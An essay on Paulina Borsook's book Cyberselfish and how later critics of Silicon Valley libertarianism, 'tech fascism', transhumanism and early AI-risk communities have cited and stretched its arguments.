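# How later critics of technology and AI culture have used Paulina Borsook's Cyberselfish

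## What Cyberselfish argued

*Cyberselfish: A Critical Romp Through the Terribly Libertarian Culture of High-Tech* (2000), by the American writer Paulina Borsook, is about the hostility to government she met among Silicon Valley's engineers, investors and editors in the 1980s and 1990s. The industry she described now builds artificial intelligence, and critics of the billionaires who own and fund it cite her as an early witness to how such people think. The Nerd Reich titled its interview with her *Paulina Borsook Saw Tech Fascism Coming*. Reason, a leading American libertarian magazine, replied in *The Cyberselfish Revival Shows Libertarianism Continues To Be Misunderstood* (2025) that nobody needed to be a visionary in 2000 to see that big technology companies would have great influence.

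### From essay to book

Borsook grew up in Pasadena, California, among the families of engineers at Caltech and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. She studied psycholinguistics at Berkeley and in 1981 took a job at a software company, because that was where people with arts degrees could find work. She then worked at computer magazines, and from 1993 she wrote for *Wired*, a new San Francisco magazine that treated computing as a culture and a style. Some readers accused her of writing as an outsider. She responded in *Paulina Borsook* (2000), a discussion that Castellani, Martin and Brown opened on The WELL, an early online forum. She said she had been online since 1987, had attended the first commercial conference about the internet that year, and had been one of the first couple of hundred paying members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

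She offered New York publishers a book on the subject in 1994. In *Cyberselfish*, the transcript of a talk at Yale on 19 September 2000, Borsook (2001) recalled one editor replying that nobody published books about the culture of Detroit car workers either. In July 1996 the left-leaning magazine *Mother Jones* printed her essay "Cyberselfish", and the British monthly *Prospect* ran Borsook's *Cyber selfish* (1996) that November. The book's introduction, excerpted at length in Mars Hill Audio's *The libertarian spawning ground of tech bros*, describes the reaction. Two Usenet groups (public discussion boards) were devoted to attacking the essay and its author. Young people at San Francisco start-ups wrote to say they had never heard this version of events before.

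HardWired, the book arm of *Wired*'s parent company, signed the book but cancelled the contract after Borsook criticised the magazine in an online interview, according to Heise's *The religion of technolibertarianism*. Broadway Books took over the book but also fell out with her. PublicAffairs, then a new house, bought it in April 1999 and published it in 2000, and Zando reissued it under the Tin House imprint in September 2026. Because of the delay, some of the material was dated by the time the book first appeared. Salon's reviewer, a former *Wired* editor, felt "trapped in late 1996" throughout, and anyone who cites the book as a portrait of the dot-com boom at its height is often citing material from several years earlier.

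### What she meant by technolibertarianism

Technolibertarianism is Borsook's word for a mindset, common in high tech, that distrusts government and trusts markets. At Yale she admitted to using "libertarian" "in a weasel-word, screwy way". She disliked coining words, and "libertarian" was the closest existing one she could find for a culture that struck her as "loonily anti-government". "What I am really talking about is mindset," she said. She had little interest in the Libertarian Party or in the quarrels between libertarians and followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, and the people she meant might be registered Republicans, registered Democrats or indifferent to politics. The book's introduction describes a range of views, from the eighteenth-century liberal's preference for a small state, through social Darwinism, to anarcho-capitalism, the view that markets can replace the state altogether.

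A definition this wide is hard to test. In *Cybersilly*, his review for Reason, Brian Doherty noted Borsook's concession that political scientists found internet users voting much like everyone else. That finding is consistent with her definition, which concerns outlook rather than votes. But the definition also covers people who reject the label. In an interview with Scoville, *Of greed, technolibertarianism and geek omnipotence*, she described computer people who insist that they are not libertarians, unlike "that wacko over there", and then complain that the government is in people's lives too much. On The WELL, she half-jokingly thanked people who sent her hostile messages for proving her point. If agreement, denial and anger all count as evidence for her claim, no single reply can count against it. Comparing how common these attitudes are in high tech and elsewhere could test the claim,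 but Borsook did not attempt this.

### The argument

Borsook told the Yale audience that no sector of society "has benefited more and suffered less from the government ...". According to the 1996 essay, without government there would be no internet and no microprocessor industry, since early computers came out of publicly funded electronics research. The essay adds that Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon would not be turning out trained engineers on the same scale, and that without regulation nobody could secure a profit from intellectual property. She told Scoville that the early internet did not need to make any money for about fifteen years. Her example of ingratitude was Cisco, which makes networking equipment. The federal government was its main customer in the late 1980s, yet a friend at *Business Week* told her of mutterings about the government threat on the monthly call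 with Cisco's chief executive.

Besides the subsidies, Borsook pointed to the ordinary order that a working state provides. In a passage that Rubin (2000) quotes in *The cyberfuture may not compute*, she asks whether the reader would rather do business in Russia or in Northern California, where the power mostly stays on, the banks are mostly honest and "people don't have to pay protection money". In the essay, she makes the same point by describing a week at a rich acquaintance's house on Lake Tahoe. He talked mainly about the local building code, which barred him from changing the outline of his enormous chalet. She reminded him of the interstate highway that had brought him there, the treated tap water his small children drank, and the environmental rules that kept the lake worth visiting.

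Doherty calls the argument from subsidy a non sequitur. Governments pave streets, but nobody credits them with every business that opens there. The Defense Department paid for network research without foreseeing the internet, and commercial investment made it large. This fairly answers anyone who says the industry owes its profits to the state. But Borsook claims only that people whom public money has helped so much have odd grounds for contempt, and Doherty's history doesn't refute that. The "suffered less" half of her sentence is weaker, because she has no way to compare one sector's grievances with another's. She also concedes that the industry had a serious grievance, having called the government's conduct in its fight against private encryption "abominable" on The WELL.

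Borsook explains this resentment by arguing that technolibertarianism works like a religion, by which she means "a set of mostly unconscious, commonly held, collective beliefs". She asks her audience to imagine an anthropologist from Mars looking at a married Eastern Orthodox priest and a lesbian Episcopalian lay worker. The two would disagree over doctrine, but the Martian would still see one tradition. In the same way, she sees a cautious believer in free markets and a militant who wants no state at all as members of one faith with many degrees of observance. When Lee asked her in 2001 for its tenets, she included "The market is the true test of everything" and "All government and regulation is bad".

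Borsook traces technolibertarianism partly to temperament. The book distinguishes a political form, which is mostly "convenient obliviousness" to what government does, from a philosophical form, which she thinks is much worse and connects with "being the solo commander of one's computer". She told Scoville that a programmer spends the day making "little, bounded universes" that respond to commands, and may come to feel that a society should respond too. She added that doctors and lawyers also think they could run the world. She also points to old injuries and discomfort with being human. The essay describes suburban nerds using new money to take revenge on those who made them feel small. Times Higher Education's *Bullied nerds exact financial revenge* (2000) reports that she saw the wish to transcend the body through technology as a kind of self-loathing.

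The Pasadena engineers Borsook grew up among are the best evidence that temperament is not a full explanation. They too built technical systems for a living, yet by her account they believed that government could do great and good things. Borsook partly saw this problem, writing on The WELL that in another culture the geek's urge to tinker and improve might produce "policy-wonkish, good-government types". Doherty makes a similar argument from the libertarian side, noting that Friedrich Hayek, an economist libertarians revere, blamed the engineering mindset for socialism and central planning.

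Borsook's historical account at Yale is more convincing. The culture formed in the 1970s and 1980s, when Vietnam and Watergate had soured Americans on government and starting a company was still eccentric, so its members had some reason to present themselves as outsiders. By 2000, both presidential candidates were courting the technology industry and Wall Street was financing it, but its members still talked like rebels.

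Borsook says in the essay that Silicon Valley's ideology "will come to matter because it controls a huge amount of money" and that its holders will shape public policy while knowing little of history or politics. She also worried that people outside the industry would imitate it. At Yale she attacked proposals to demand a return on investment from a ballet and to run schools like start-ups, asking what happens to the children "who aren't best of breed". She told Heise that the danger was outsiders coming to believe that technologists are "the philosopher-princes of our day".

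### Types and scenes

Borsook sorts technolibertarians into ravers and gilders. Ravers are neo-hippies who hope that through the internet, without government acting as a parent, "we will all communicate and love one another" (quoted by Perkins in *Geek Critique*). Their favourite slogan, "information wants to be free", comes from a remark by Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Borsook points out that they leave out the rest of his remark, that information also wants to be expensive. Gilders are social conservatives "in love with the spirit of enterprise". They are named after George Gilder, a former Republican speechwriter who moved from attacking feminism to praising entrepreneurs and the microchip. Ravers and gilders would agree on very little about sex, drugs and the family, so Borsook needed a word for a mindset and could not use a party's name.

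Cypherpunks were activists who wanted strong encryption in private hands, beyond the reach of the state. According to Borsook, their online postings imagined a future of anonymous transactions and untraceable, untaxable wealth, with clever men in charge. She wrote that they see government with "an angry adolescent's view of all authority as the Pig Parent". She agreed with much of their cause but objected that they feared the state and overlooked the corporations that also collect personal data. Cisler (2000), who had attended the early conferences where cypherpunks met government cryptographers, thought her portrait of them accurate but a little old. But the writer R. U. Sirius, also a critic of right-wing technolibertarians, complained on The WELL that the book badly misdescribed something he had taken part in.

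The opening chapter of *Cyberselfish* spends longest on the scene around Bionomics, a theory that Michael Rothschild set out in a book of that name. Borsook writes that Dan Lynch, founder of the trade show Interop, mentioned an interest in economics over dinner in San Francisco in mid-1993. The next day he sent her Rothschild's book and an invitation to the first Bionomics conference. The theory could be summed up on a bumper sticker as "the economy is a rain forest". The reasoning was that nobody can design or manage a rain forest, and it flourishes when left alone, so government should leave the economy alone too. Lynch bought and gave away so many copies of the book that the publisher ordered a second printing, and the venture capital firm Accel had already sent it out as its Christmas gift for 1990. Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, gave the keynote at the third conference.

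Borsook replies that the metaphor can support whatever its user wants. A Bionomics mailing likened protected industries to Hawaii's sheltered species, quaint and doomed. She answers that rats from visiting ships devastated Hawaii's birds, which had evolved no defences. She adds that *Sports Illustrated* lost money for years under its parent company's protection before it turned a profit. She also asks who fails to thrive in the forest. The son of her mother's gardener earned a computer science degree from California State University, Los Angeles, where high-tech companies seldom recruited. He found no job in the field and went into his father's business. One man's career cannot show how an industry hires, but it illustrates her suspicion that economic "fitness" is often another name for class.

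Borsook knew *Wired* from the inside. She told a Yale audience that it was a "libertarian propaganda rag" that both reflected and shaped the values of Northern California's high-tech community. For the book, she went through its first few years of articles, news stories and opinion pieces, and she told Heise that the consistency of the anti-government line shocked even her. Salon's reviewer, who had worked at *Wired*, accepted this description of the magazine around 1994. But he complained that she hardly looked at it after Condé Nast bought it in 1998, when it had changed editors and, in his view, politics.

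Her evidence is thinnest on philanthropy. The essay puts the industry's workers near the bottom of all sectors in charitable giving but names no survey. In the interview with Scoville, she said that the typical charitable act in high tech was to build a website for a non-profit or donate computers. She contrasted this with a remark by Bill Hewlett, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, who said of schemes to teach business skills to the poor, "Yes, but first you have to feed them."

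The book also gives figures on charitable giving, which Doherty checked. Borsook noted that the local fundraising goal of the charity United Way had not risen in the 1990s, and that San Jose's charities did not take in twice the national average although incomes there were double. She also cited a local foundation's survey, in which residents gave away about 2 per cent of their income, close to the national rate. Doherty found in the same survey that 83 per cent of Silicon Valley households gave to charity, against 69 per cent nationally, and that 40 per cent of the giving went outside the area, which may explain United Way's flat fundraising goal. The survey covered residents of every income and trade, so it cannot show how generous the newly rich of high tech were, but it does not support the charge that they were unusually stingy.

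### How she knew

Borsook called the book "gonzo anthropology", meaning a subjective account by someone who had lived among the people she described. She went to conferences and trade shows, made friends with programmers, eavesdropped, interviewed and read, but ran no survey. After six months of floundering, she found her structure in a personal ad in a Santa Cruz paper, and in the introduction she treats such ads as evidence of what people in the region took for granted. In a discussion on The WELL (Lebkowsky, Borsook and Martin, 2000), she said that she usually talked to ten people where others would talk to one, and that the book "cant meet the test of journalism", because much of it rests on anecdote, experience and analysis as well as reporting. Bailey, in *Paulina Borsook*, quotes her as saying that she was not building an argument "in a policy-wonk sense".

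The nearest thing to outside confirmation came from J. A. English-Lueck, an anthropologist at San Jose State University whose team was conducting a long ethnography of Silicon Valley. Borsook phoned English-Lueck while researching the book and described free-market fundamentalism, and rugged individualists who depended on networks and subsidies they did not see. "Oh that!" English-Lueck replied. "We see that all the time!" Trained fieldworkers had therefore met the same attitudes independently, though the only record of the exchange is Borsook's, and English-Lueck was responding to Borsook's description. A study of Silicon Valley also could not show that the rest of the industry was the same, and Borsook thought it was not. She found the mindset weaker around Boston's Route 128 and regarded Microsoft, near Seattle, as a separate world.

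## Use in critiques of Thiel, Musk and Silicon Valley libertarianism

### Golumbia's cyberlibertarians

*Cyberselfish* sold poorly, but a few critics of digital politics kept reading it, including David Golumbia, an American scholar of literature and computing. In *Cyberlibertarians' Digital Deletion of the Left*, a 2013 essay in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Golumbia asked why the left had lost so much ground while a technology supposed to spread democracy was reaching nearly everyone. He partly blamed cyberlibertarianism, which he described as the view that widespread computerisation naturally produces democracy and freedom. He credited the introduction of the term in the 1990s to the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, the American philosopher of technology Langdon Winner, and Borsook.

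The credit is too generous, because only Winner coined "cyberlibertarianism". Barbrook and Cameron wrote about a "Californian Ideology", and Borsook used the word "technolibertarianism". Golumbia cites her as one of several sources for the observation that such a worldview was prominent in Silicon Valley. For a definition he quotes Winner, who described an ecstatic enthusiasm for life online joined to "radical, right-wing libertarian ideas" about freedom, economics and politics.

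Golumbia lists some overt libertarians who are also digital utopians, among them Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, John Perry Barlow and Kevin Kelly, but his main target is the left. He argues that left-wing writers who scrutinize everyone else's politics side with libertarians when the subject is computers. His example is their enthusiasm for open-source software, which the libertarian Eric Raymond helped to start as a commercial version of Richard Stallman's free software. Borsook's book partly supports his argument. She also thought that the libertarian mindset reached Democrats and people who refused the label, and the people she called "ravers" expected the internet to set everyone free. But she drew her evidence from people in and around the computer industry, so it is weak evidence about activists elsewhere.

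Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarianism*, published in 2024 after his death, defines the term as the belief that digital technology is or should be beyond the oversight of democratic governments. This definition is closer to Borsook's subject than the general utopianism of 2013. Gil Durán, the journalist who did most to revive interest in her, learned of her from the book's first chapter.

### Gilder, twenty years on

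David Gerard's *Creationism on the Blockchain* uses the book more narrowly, to explain who George Gilder was. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, was reviewing *Life After Google* (2018), in which Gilder predicted that blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, would replace Google's way of doing business. He wrote the review for the journal boundary 2 online after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which he mentions. Gerard draws on Borsook's account of Gilder's part in the early *Wired*, quoting her remark that Gilder "appeared to have found God in a microchip" and another about "a phallus worship he has in common with Ayn Rand".

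This is the most careful use anyone has made of the book. Borsook wrote for *Wired* during those years, so she is a good source on Gilder's standing there, and Gerard's case against blockchains does not depend on her. Another review in boundary 2, of Joanne McNeil's *Lurking* (2020), places *Cyberselfish* among earlier feminist critiques of techno-utopian libertarianism, and Borsook's pages on Gilder support that description too.

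Gerard's review also bears on Borsook's two types, gilders and ravers, although he doesn't make that connection. She thought that both hated government and loved money. By 2018 Gilder was calling Silicon Valley's outlook "neo-Marxist". He objected to Google giving its services away, and he condemned open source and the Burning Man festival as a cult of the commons. These are things that ravers love. Yet he had also told Reason that Bitcoin was "the perfect libertarian solution to the money enigma", which brought him close to the cypherpunks. The alliance Borsook described was less stable than it looked in the 1990s, but its hostility to government lasted.

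### The revival

In autumn 2025 Durán was writing a book about technology billionaires when he read an essay by a longtime *Wired* editor who said he had missed Silicon Valley's political turn. Annoyed, Durán posted a Bluesky thread about Borsook, a *Wired* writer who had noticed it, and reprinted the thread in The Nerd Reich as *She Warned About Silicon Valley 25 Years Ago. We Ignored Her*. Readers sent money to Borsook, who is disabled and was relying on a fundraising page. Durán then interviewed her on his podcast, and second-hand copies of *Cyberselfish* sold out. In a later post, *Cyberselfish returns!*, he says the thread helped bring about the book's reissue.

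The thread took the book's types, its warning about surveillance and its psychology. Durán wrote that the gilders "are the Peter Thiel types, more overtly focused on money and power". Durán added Thiel's name, which appears in none of the passages that he and the other revivalists quote. In 2000, Thiel and Musk were both involved with a young payments company, later PayPal, and much of Borsook's material was already several years old. Durán's description of the type also differs from hers. Her gilders were social conservatives who admired enterprise, and she told him in the interview that both types thought it important to make as much money as possible. Thiel still fits her description fairly well. Gerard reports that Thiel is a fan of *Life After Google* and calls him Gilder's friend.

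David Streitfeld profiled Borsook for the New York Times in November 2025. According to the extracts in The Nerd Reich's *Tech critic Paulina Borsook profiled in New York Times*, he wrote that she had watched the dot-com boom turn a "sober, civic-minded and egalitarian" community into something toxic. She similarly told Durán that Silicon Valley in the 1980s had people like the members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, who worried about privacy and surveillance. They retired or died, she said, and after Netscape went public, money attracted a different sort of person. She added that the industry used to have more women and be much less sexist. But at Yale in 2000 she had dated the anti-government culture to the 1970s and 1980s. If that is right, the culture predated the boom, which can only have enlarged it.

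Streitfeld also attributes to Silicon Valley the belief that people could and should be "programmed just like a computer". The passage Durán quotes most often from the book instead gives a reason to prefer machines, which is that computers are more controllable than any human will ever be. Streitfeld's profile also supplied the revival's best-known line, Borsook's "It's terrible that I was right". In June 2026 the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna put it in a headline, next to the statement that she had seen technofascism being born. In that article, *Cyberegoiści z Doliny Krzemowej*, Bazylewicz (2026) writes that Borsook noticed the beginnings of this ideology before Facebook and before Musk, Thiel and Bezos. But Bezos, at least, was already famous when the book came out.

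Durán's foreword to the September 2026 reissue, published as The Nerd Reich's *‘The ghost was right’* (2026), calls the book "a work of prophecy" and the "missing instruction manual" for a present catastrophe. He claims that every figure in today's headlines already existed "in miniature" in the 1990s, and gives as examples the government contractor who dismantles an agency, the venture capitalist who builds a private city and the cryptocurrency magnate who preaches against democracy. Borsook's example of Cisco is a reasonable precedent for the contractor. The cypherpunks' anonymous transactions anticipate the magnate's business, and those cypherpunks who wanted no state at all did not want democracy either. Durán quotes nothing from Borsook to support the example of the private city.

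Durán also explains how Borsook came to see what others missed. When she was fourteen, a classmate shot her in the head, leaving her with a lasting brain injury. Durán thinks this taught her how much people depend on each other and on public services. That experience may explain her sympathies, but it has no bearing on whether she was right. Borsook gave Durán a plainer explanation of her method, which was that she listened to what people said while other reporters looked at the product.

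In the same interview, Borsook was more modest about her foresight than her admirers are. She had not thought the book ahead of its time. "I was describing what I was seeing then," she said. When Durán reminded her of a personal ad she had quoted, in which an "Ayn Rand enthusiast" and high-tech entrepreneur sought a "libertarian-oriented female", she said she had found it laughable at the time and not very scary. What surprised her later was that nothing had held the culture back. She had expected the Bay Area's liberal politics, and the people in computing who cared about freedom and privacy, to correct it. She therefore did not foresee the present outcome, though she did identify what needed correcting. In Plutopia News Network's *Paulina Borsook on Tech, AI, and Billionaire Madness*, she described the book as a series of snapshots of subcultures, which is a fairer description than "instruction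 manual".

Other readers in 2026 made smaller claims. Anna Merlan, who profiled Borsook for *Mother Jones* that August, stressed how funny the book is and compared its author to a fish watching an invasive species foul her tank. *Wired*, which Borsook had criticised, profiled her in September and scheduled a stage interview for 8 October. The advertisement, KQED's *WIRED's Uncanny Valley Live, feat. Cyberselfish Author Paulina Borsook*, praises her "prescient critique of Silicon Valley's technolibertarian streak" but does not mention fascism. In Argentina, Muro's *Ciberegoísmo* (2026) presented the book as an antidote to the industry's habit of passing off old things as new. For that purpose, it is enough that the book is old and recognisable.

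### From "libertarian" to "fascist"

Durán's interview opens with "Tech fascism is here", and he later says that tech libertarianism has "morphed" into it. He doesn't define tech fascism, but he gives examples: Musk uses his platform X to promote far-right movements, Thiel disdains democracy, and technology companies build surveillance and military systems for an authoritarian state. At a New York event transcribed in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026), Durán said his own book was about "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who intend to use cryptocurrency and AI to end democracy and countries like the United States.

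Some of these projects would strengthen the state and others would abolish it, but all of them would escape democratic control. On this point the connection with technolibertarianism is plausible, because someone who hates government for letting voters restrain him may not object to holding power himself.

Durán finds this connection in a paragraph of *Cyberselfish* that he calls "tech fascism in a nutshell". In it Borsook describes people who cannot reconcile being an individual with "the demands of participating in society". They prefer to command a computer alone, because computers are "rule-based, controllable, fixable, and comprehensible" and humans are not. She concludes that such people "make a philosophy out of a personality defect". Taken literally, the passage describes withdrawal from other people rather than an attempt to control them.

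In the foreword, Durán also shortens one of Borsook's phrases. He writes of a "scary, psychologically brittle" mentality, but Borsook's own noun, as quoted in Brian Doherty's 2000 review for Reason, was "prepolitical autism". Both omitted words matter. Borsook told Durán that she is not supposed to use "autism" in this way any more, and he said he would sooner blame the effects of great wealth and power. Few people would defend her diagnosis now, but blaming wealth is a different theory, since her programmers had the trait before they had the money. It also makes technology less important to the explanation. Borsook herself recalled the robber barons of the nineteenth century and the sociologist Philip Slater's *Wealth Addiction*, a 1981 book about people who could not stop grasping, published before Silicon Valley was widely known. "Prepolitical" places the trait beneath any political programme,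 including fascism.

Durán extends the passage to politics through the example of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin suits this purpose because he wanted to redesign the internet and the country along the same lines. After the book appeared, he began two projects. One was a plan for American government modelled on monarchy or corporate dictatorship, which attracted Thiel's attention. The other, Urbit, was an attempt to rebuild the internet from scratch, with large tracts of it for sale. Durán says Yarvin himself called it digital feudalism.

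Yet when Durán raised Yarvin with her, Borsook praised the people who built ARPANET, the government research network from which the internet grew. She called them "sweet, smart, information sharing geeks" and said they were egalitarian and self-policing. They too gave orders to computers all day, so her example also counts against Golumbia's argument that computing is "intrinsically hierarchical and shaped by identification with power". That argument, if it were right, would supply the step missing from her paragraph.

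Thiel's essay "The Education of a Libertarian" is better evidence than Yarvin's projects, because in it Thiel explains his own change of mind. "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," he wrote in 2009 for the online journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He thought voters would not choose capitalism, partly because of the growth of welfare and women's suffrage, though he later added that nobody should lose the vote. He proposed to escape from politics altogether, into cyberspace, outer space or settlements at sea. He ended by suggesting that the fate of the world might depend on a single person who builds "the machinery of freedom".

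Borsook's solo commander and the failure to reconcile the individual with society are both easy to recognise in that last sentence. But in 2009 Thiel wanted to get away from the state, whereas a fascist wants to run it. His essay shows a libertarian giving up on democracy, which supports an important part of Durán's argument but not the rest. Thiel also gives reasons based on how people vote and what governments spend, and a diagnosis of his personality would not answer them.

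Borsook herself gives a more ordinary explanation for the industry's support for Donald Trump. She told Durán she doubted that many executives liked what the president was doing. In her view, they had absorbed Milton Friedman's doctrine that a company exists for its shareholders, and did not want to risk the share price. She called them "amoral, I would say, rather than immoral".

### The libertarian reply

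Doherty returned to the book in Reason in December 2025 and repeated much of his old review. His broadest complaint is that Borsook does not know what libertarians think. He says she never mentions drug laws, education, foreign policy or trade, which are among their main concerns. She also omits their central moral claim, that the state rests on legalised violence and that its use therefore needs special justification. She accuses libertarians of opposing cooperation, but he says they want society to run on voluntary cooperation.

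Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Borsook, because she was writing about a mindset. In her introduction, which Mars Hill Audio excerpts, she allows that the technolibertarian stance may be "well thought out or merely a kind of reflexive guild membership". A study of what engineers absorb from their friends can leave out foreign policy. Borsook does also give arguments. For example, in a passage Rubin quotes, she compares Russia with Northern California to argue that business needs regulation and the rule of law.

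But Borsook's definition includes eighteenth-century liberals, who wanted courts, police and enforceable contracts, so most of the Russian example does not apply to them. If she means to charge them with a personality defect too, she should answer their reasons. The definition also ends with the words "and beyond", which makes the revival's step too easy. Almost any contempt for democratic government could qualify, including fascism, and the definition would not distinguish between them.

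Doherty's strongest point is about spontaneous order, the idea that useful arrangements such as markets and languages grow out of many people's separate choices without a designer. Borsook says the idea appeals to "engineers' physics envy". Doherty replies that an engineer looks for the single best design, which is the opposite of spontaneous order, and he thinks this is why Hayek blamed engineering thinking for central planning.

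This is wrong as a claim about what engineers believed in the 1990s, since they went to Bionomics conferences. People can hold ideas that fit badly together, and Borsook was reporting that these engineers did. But she chose an easy opponent. The satirical review in *Mises Daily*, from the libertarian Mises Institute, mocks her for refuting the rain forest analogy as though free-market economics depended on it.

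The point is much stronger against Durán's reading. The technolibertarians of the opening chapter praise an economy that nobody controls, but in the paragraph Durán admires, they love computers because computers can be controlled. A recognisable sort of libertarian can hold both views, since he wants to control his own machine without interference from anyone else. But once he wants to run the country like a machine, as Yarvin does, he has abandoned the idea of the economy as a rain forest and become the kind of planner Hayek attacked.

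Doherty concludes that the present complaints about the industry have almost nothing to do with libertarianism. He too finds the executives' support for Trump alarming, given the president's hostility to trade and immigration, and he calls surveillance sinister when companies carry it out for governments. He says "tech fascism" is closer to what Durán and Borsook object to. But the better the word "fascism" fits the billionaires of 2026, the weaker the revival's case that a book about people who wanted less government predicted them. Doherty accepts one of Borsook's connections, the remark about Friedman and shareholders, and calls it more than she managed in all of *Cyberselfish*.

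His argument works less well for private power. He says people mostly chose to give companies their data in return for free services, though he concedes that the algorithms deciding what users see complicate the matter. Libertarians have a definite position on whether to regulate that exchange, and Borsook had already objected that the cypherpunks feared the state but overlooked corporations. Her complaint about what she now calls surveillance capitalism therefore does follow from the book.

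The two sides also disagree about California. Borsook told Durán that Proposition 13, the 1978 measure that capped property taxes, had wrecked a government that used to work, so newcomers such as Marissa Mayer, an early Google employee, had never seen a good one. Doherty answers that the state government's spending has since more than quadrupled after inflation, while the population has not quite doubled. His figure does not settle whether public services got worse, because it leaves out spending by the cities, counties and school districts that lost the tax revenue, and because the state took over part of their costs.

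A second libertarian reply, The Garrison Center's *No Virtue in “Cyberselfish”-ness*, compares the book with the politics of 2025 and concludes that a nationalist, protectionist industrial policy is not the future Borsook suggested. It quotes her as saying that technolibertarians "typically can't be bothered to engage in conventional political maneuvers". By contrast, the billionaires Durán describes finance candidates, and Musk helped run the government.

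## Use in critiques of transhumanism, longtermism and AI-risk communities

Borsook also appears in histories of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. This is more because of an argument she had online four years before *Cyberselfish* came out than because of the book itself.

### The debate with Max More

In August 1996, a month after *Mother Jones* printed her essay, Borsook debated Max More on HotWired, *Wired*'s website. More, a British-born philosopher, had founded the Extropians with T. O. Morrow around 1988. The mostly Californian movement combined radical technological optimism with libertarian politics. In *Posthumanity debate on HotWired*, More (1996) told the movement's email list that he was facing an "anti-transhumanist" in an eight-part exchange and urged members to post comments supporting him.

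He also thanked nine people for editing his contributions, and two of them later became important to the AI-risk communities, the researchers, funders and online groups who work on the danger of an AI catastrophe. One, the economist Robin Hanson, had a blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known writer on that danger, published many of the essays that started the Rationalist movement. The other, Anders Sandberg, spent years at Oxford working with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Borsook is not known to have had any closer contact with these communities.

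Four days after the announcement, More (1996) reported in *HotWired posthuman debate* that, according to a producer, no earlier debate had attracted so many comments by the same stage. HotWired asked the two debaters to record another half hour.

The exchange is now hard to find, and the main account of what Borsook said is a single sentence by James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) wrote that she criticized More for "selfishness, elitism and escapism". In the next sentence he adds that she went on to publish *Cyberselfish*, but he does not describe its contents. Later reference accounts of libertarian transhumanism combine the two sentences and cite the book as the source of all three charges, although Hughes's account places them in the debate.

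More's other messages make the charge of escapism more concrete. In *The Joys of Flesh*, More (1996) recalled that Borsook thought all Extropians disliked or feared their bodies and were "hell bent on dumping them". He allowed that this might be true of some, but he knew many who loved sex, surfing and working out, and he himself wanted a choice of bodies, physical and virtual. Borsook was not alone in her impression, though, since More was replying to a member who had just asked whether he was "the only extropian who likes the flesh".

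That December, in a thread about how to present Extropian ideas to outsiders, the seventeen-year-old Yudkowsky (1996) discussed uploading (moving a mind into a computer). He proposed saying that anyone who still wanted a physical body after becoming superintelligent would undoubtedly be free to keep it. He doubted this would be much of a choice, because by then "the correct choice will be totally obvious".

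Some evidence also supports the charge of elitism. During the debate David Musick, one of More's supporters, warned people who preferred to keep their limitations that these "will cost you your existence". Another member objected that this sounded like a threat. In his reply to the list, More (1996) agreed that the wording would put readers off, but said he understood and appreciated what Musick meant. He was also frustrated that readers on HotWired were again calling the movement a cult. Musick's warning would have done little to reassure anyone who already shared Borsook's suspicions.

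### Transcendence as self-loathing

The Extropians were probably not among the main subjects of *Cyberselfish*. The jacket of the first edition does not name them, listing only ravers, gilders, cypherpunks, anarcho-capitalists and "other Silicon Valley life forms". Borsook also did not mention them when she summarised the book at Yale in 2000 or in her 2001 interview with Heise.

Borsook's claim most relevant to transhumanism is that wanting to transcend being human through technology is a kind of self-loathing. Wendy Grossman, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, found this odd, "as if every religion throughout human history had not aimed at transcendence". "Every" is too strong, since much religious practice concerns harvests, families and ordinary conduct, but her objection works just as well with "many". If monks and mystics have had the same wish for thousands of years,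 it cannot be a symptom found only in people who work with computers.

Borsook could answer that she calls technolibertarianism a religion herself, and that plenty of religious people have despised the flesh. That would save the diagnosis, but it would then describe a very old human habit and tell the reader little about high tech. More's answer is simpler. He took pleasure in his body, spent a lot of time keeping it in condition, and wanted to add to what it could do. Someone can want a better body without hating the present one, and evidence of the wish is therefore not evidence of the loathing. (The similar phrase "body-loathing" is not Borsook's. Hughes credits it to the critic Mark Dery, whose *Escape Velocity* attacked the Extropians in the 1990s.)

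### What Hughes used her for

Hughes wanted transhumanists to give up libertarianism, and he cites Borsook and Dery as examples of the criticism that libertarianism had brought on the movement. In his abstract, he writes that transhumanism grew out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and generally held a militant version of that culture's libertarianism. Borsook took a similar view of high tech in general.

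Unlike Borsook, Hughes had figures. In a poll of the Extropians' email list in February and March 2002, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15 per cent chose other positions, most of which involved only a minimal state. More than 80 per cent were men and more than half were under thirty. The respondents may not have been typical even of the list, but the results agree with what members said about themselves. Twelve days before More announced the HotWired debate, a pseudonymous member, Twirlip of Greymist (1996), replied in *POL* to a worry about the movement's individualism: "We are libertarian SO-loving transhumanists. Plus Lyle." "SO" stood for spontaneous order, then one of the movement's five official principles. Borsook would not have had to stretch the word "libertarian" to cover most Extropians, as she did to cover engineers who rejected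 it.

In 2000 More replaced "Spontaneous Order" with two milder principles, "Open Society" and "Self-Direction". He wrote that to demand freedom without responsibility is "an adolescent's demand for license", which sounds like what Borsook wrote about the cypherpunks. To explain the change, Hughes points to More's maturing and to the growing number of transhumanists who were not libertarians, many of them European, but he does not say that Borsook changed More's mind. Bostrom had organised the World Transhumanist Association in 1997 partly to make room for these non-libertarians.

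### Goertzel and the link to AI

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, shows how this movement is connected with later concern about AI. In his September essay *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) described Extropianism as "libertarian transhumanism" and said that the vast majority of its members wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He counted Yudkowsky among "the more interesting young Extropians". While others worked on life extension or robots, Yudkowsky proposed to build a computer cleverer than people and let it solve the remaining problems. His design, "seed AI", was a moderately intelligent program that could make itself steadily smarter by rewriting its own code. Discussion on his email list led to the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading organisation in the study of AI risk. The Singularity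 is the moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours, and Singularitarianism is the belief that this moment is coming and that bringing it about well matters more than almost anything else.

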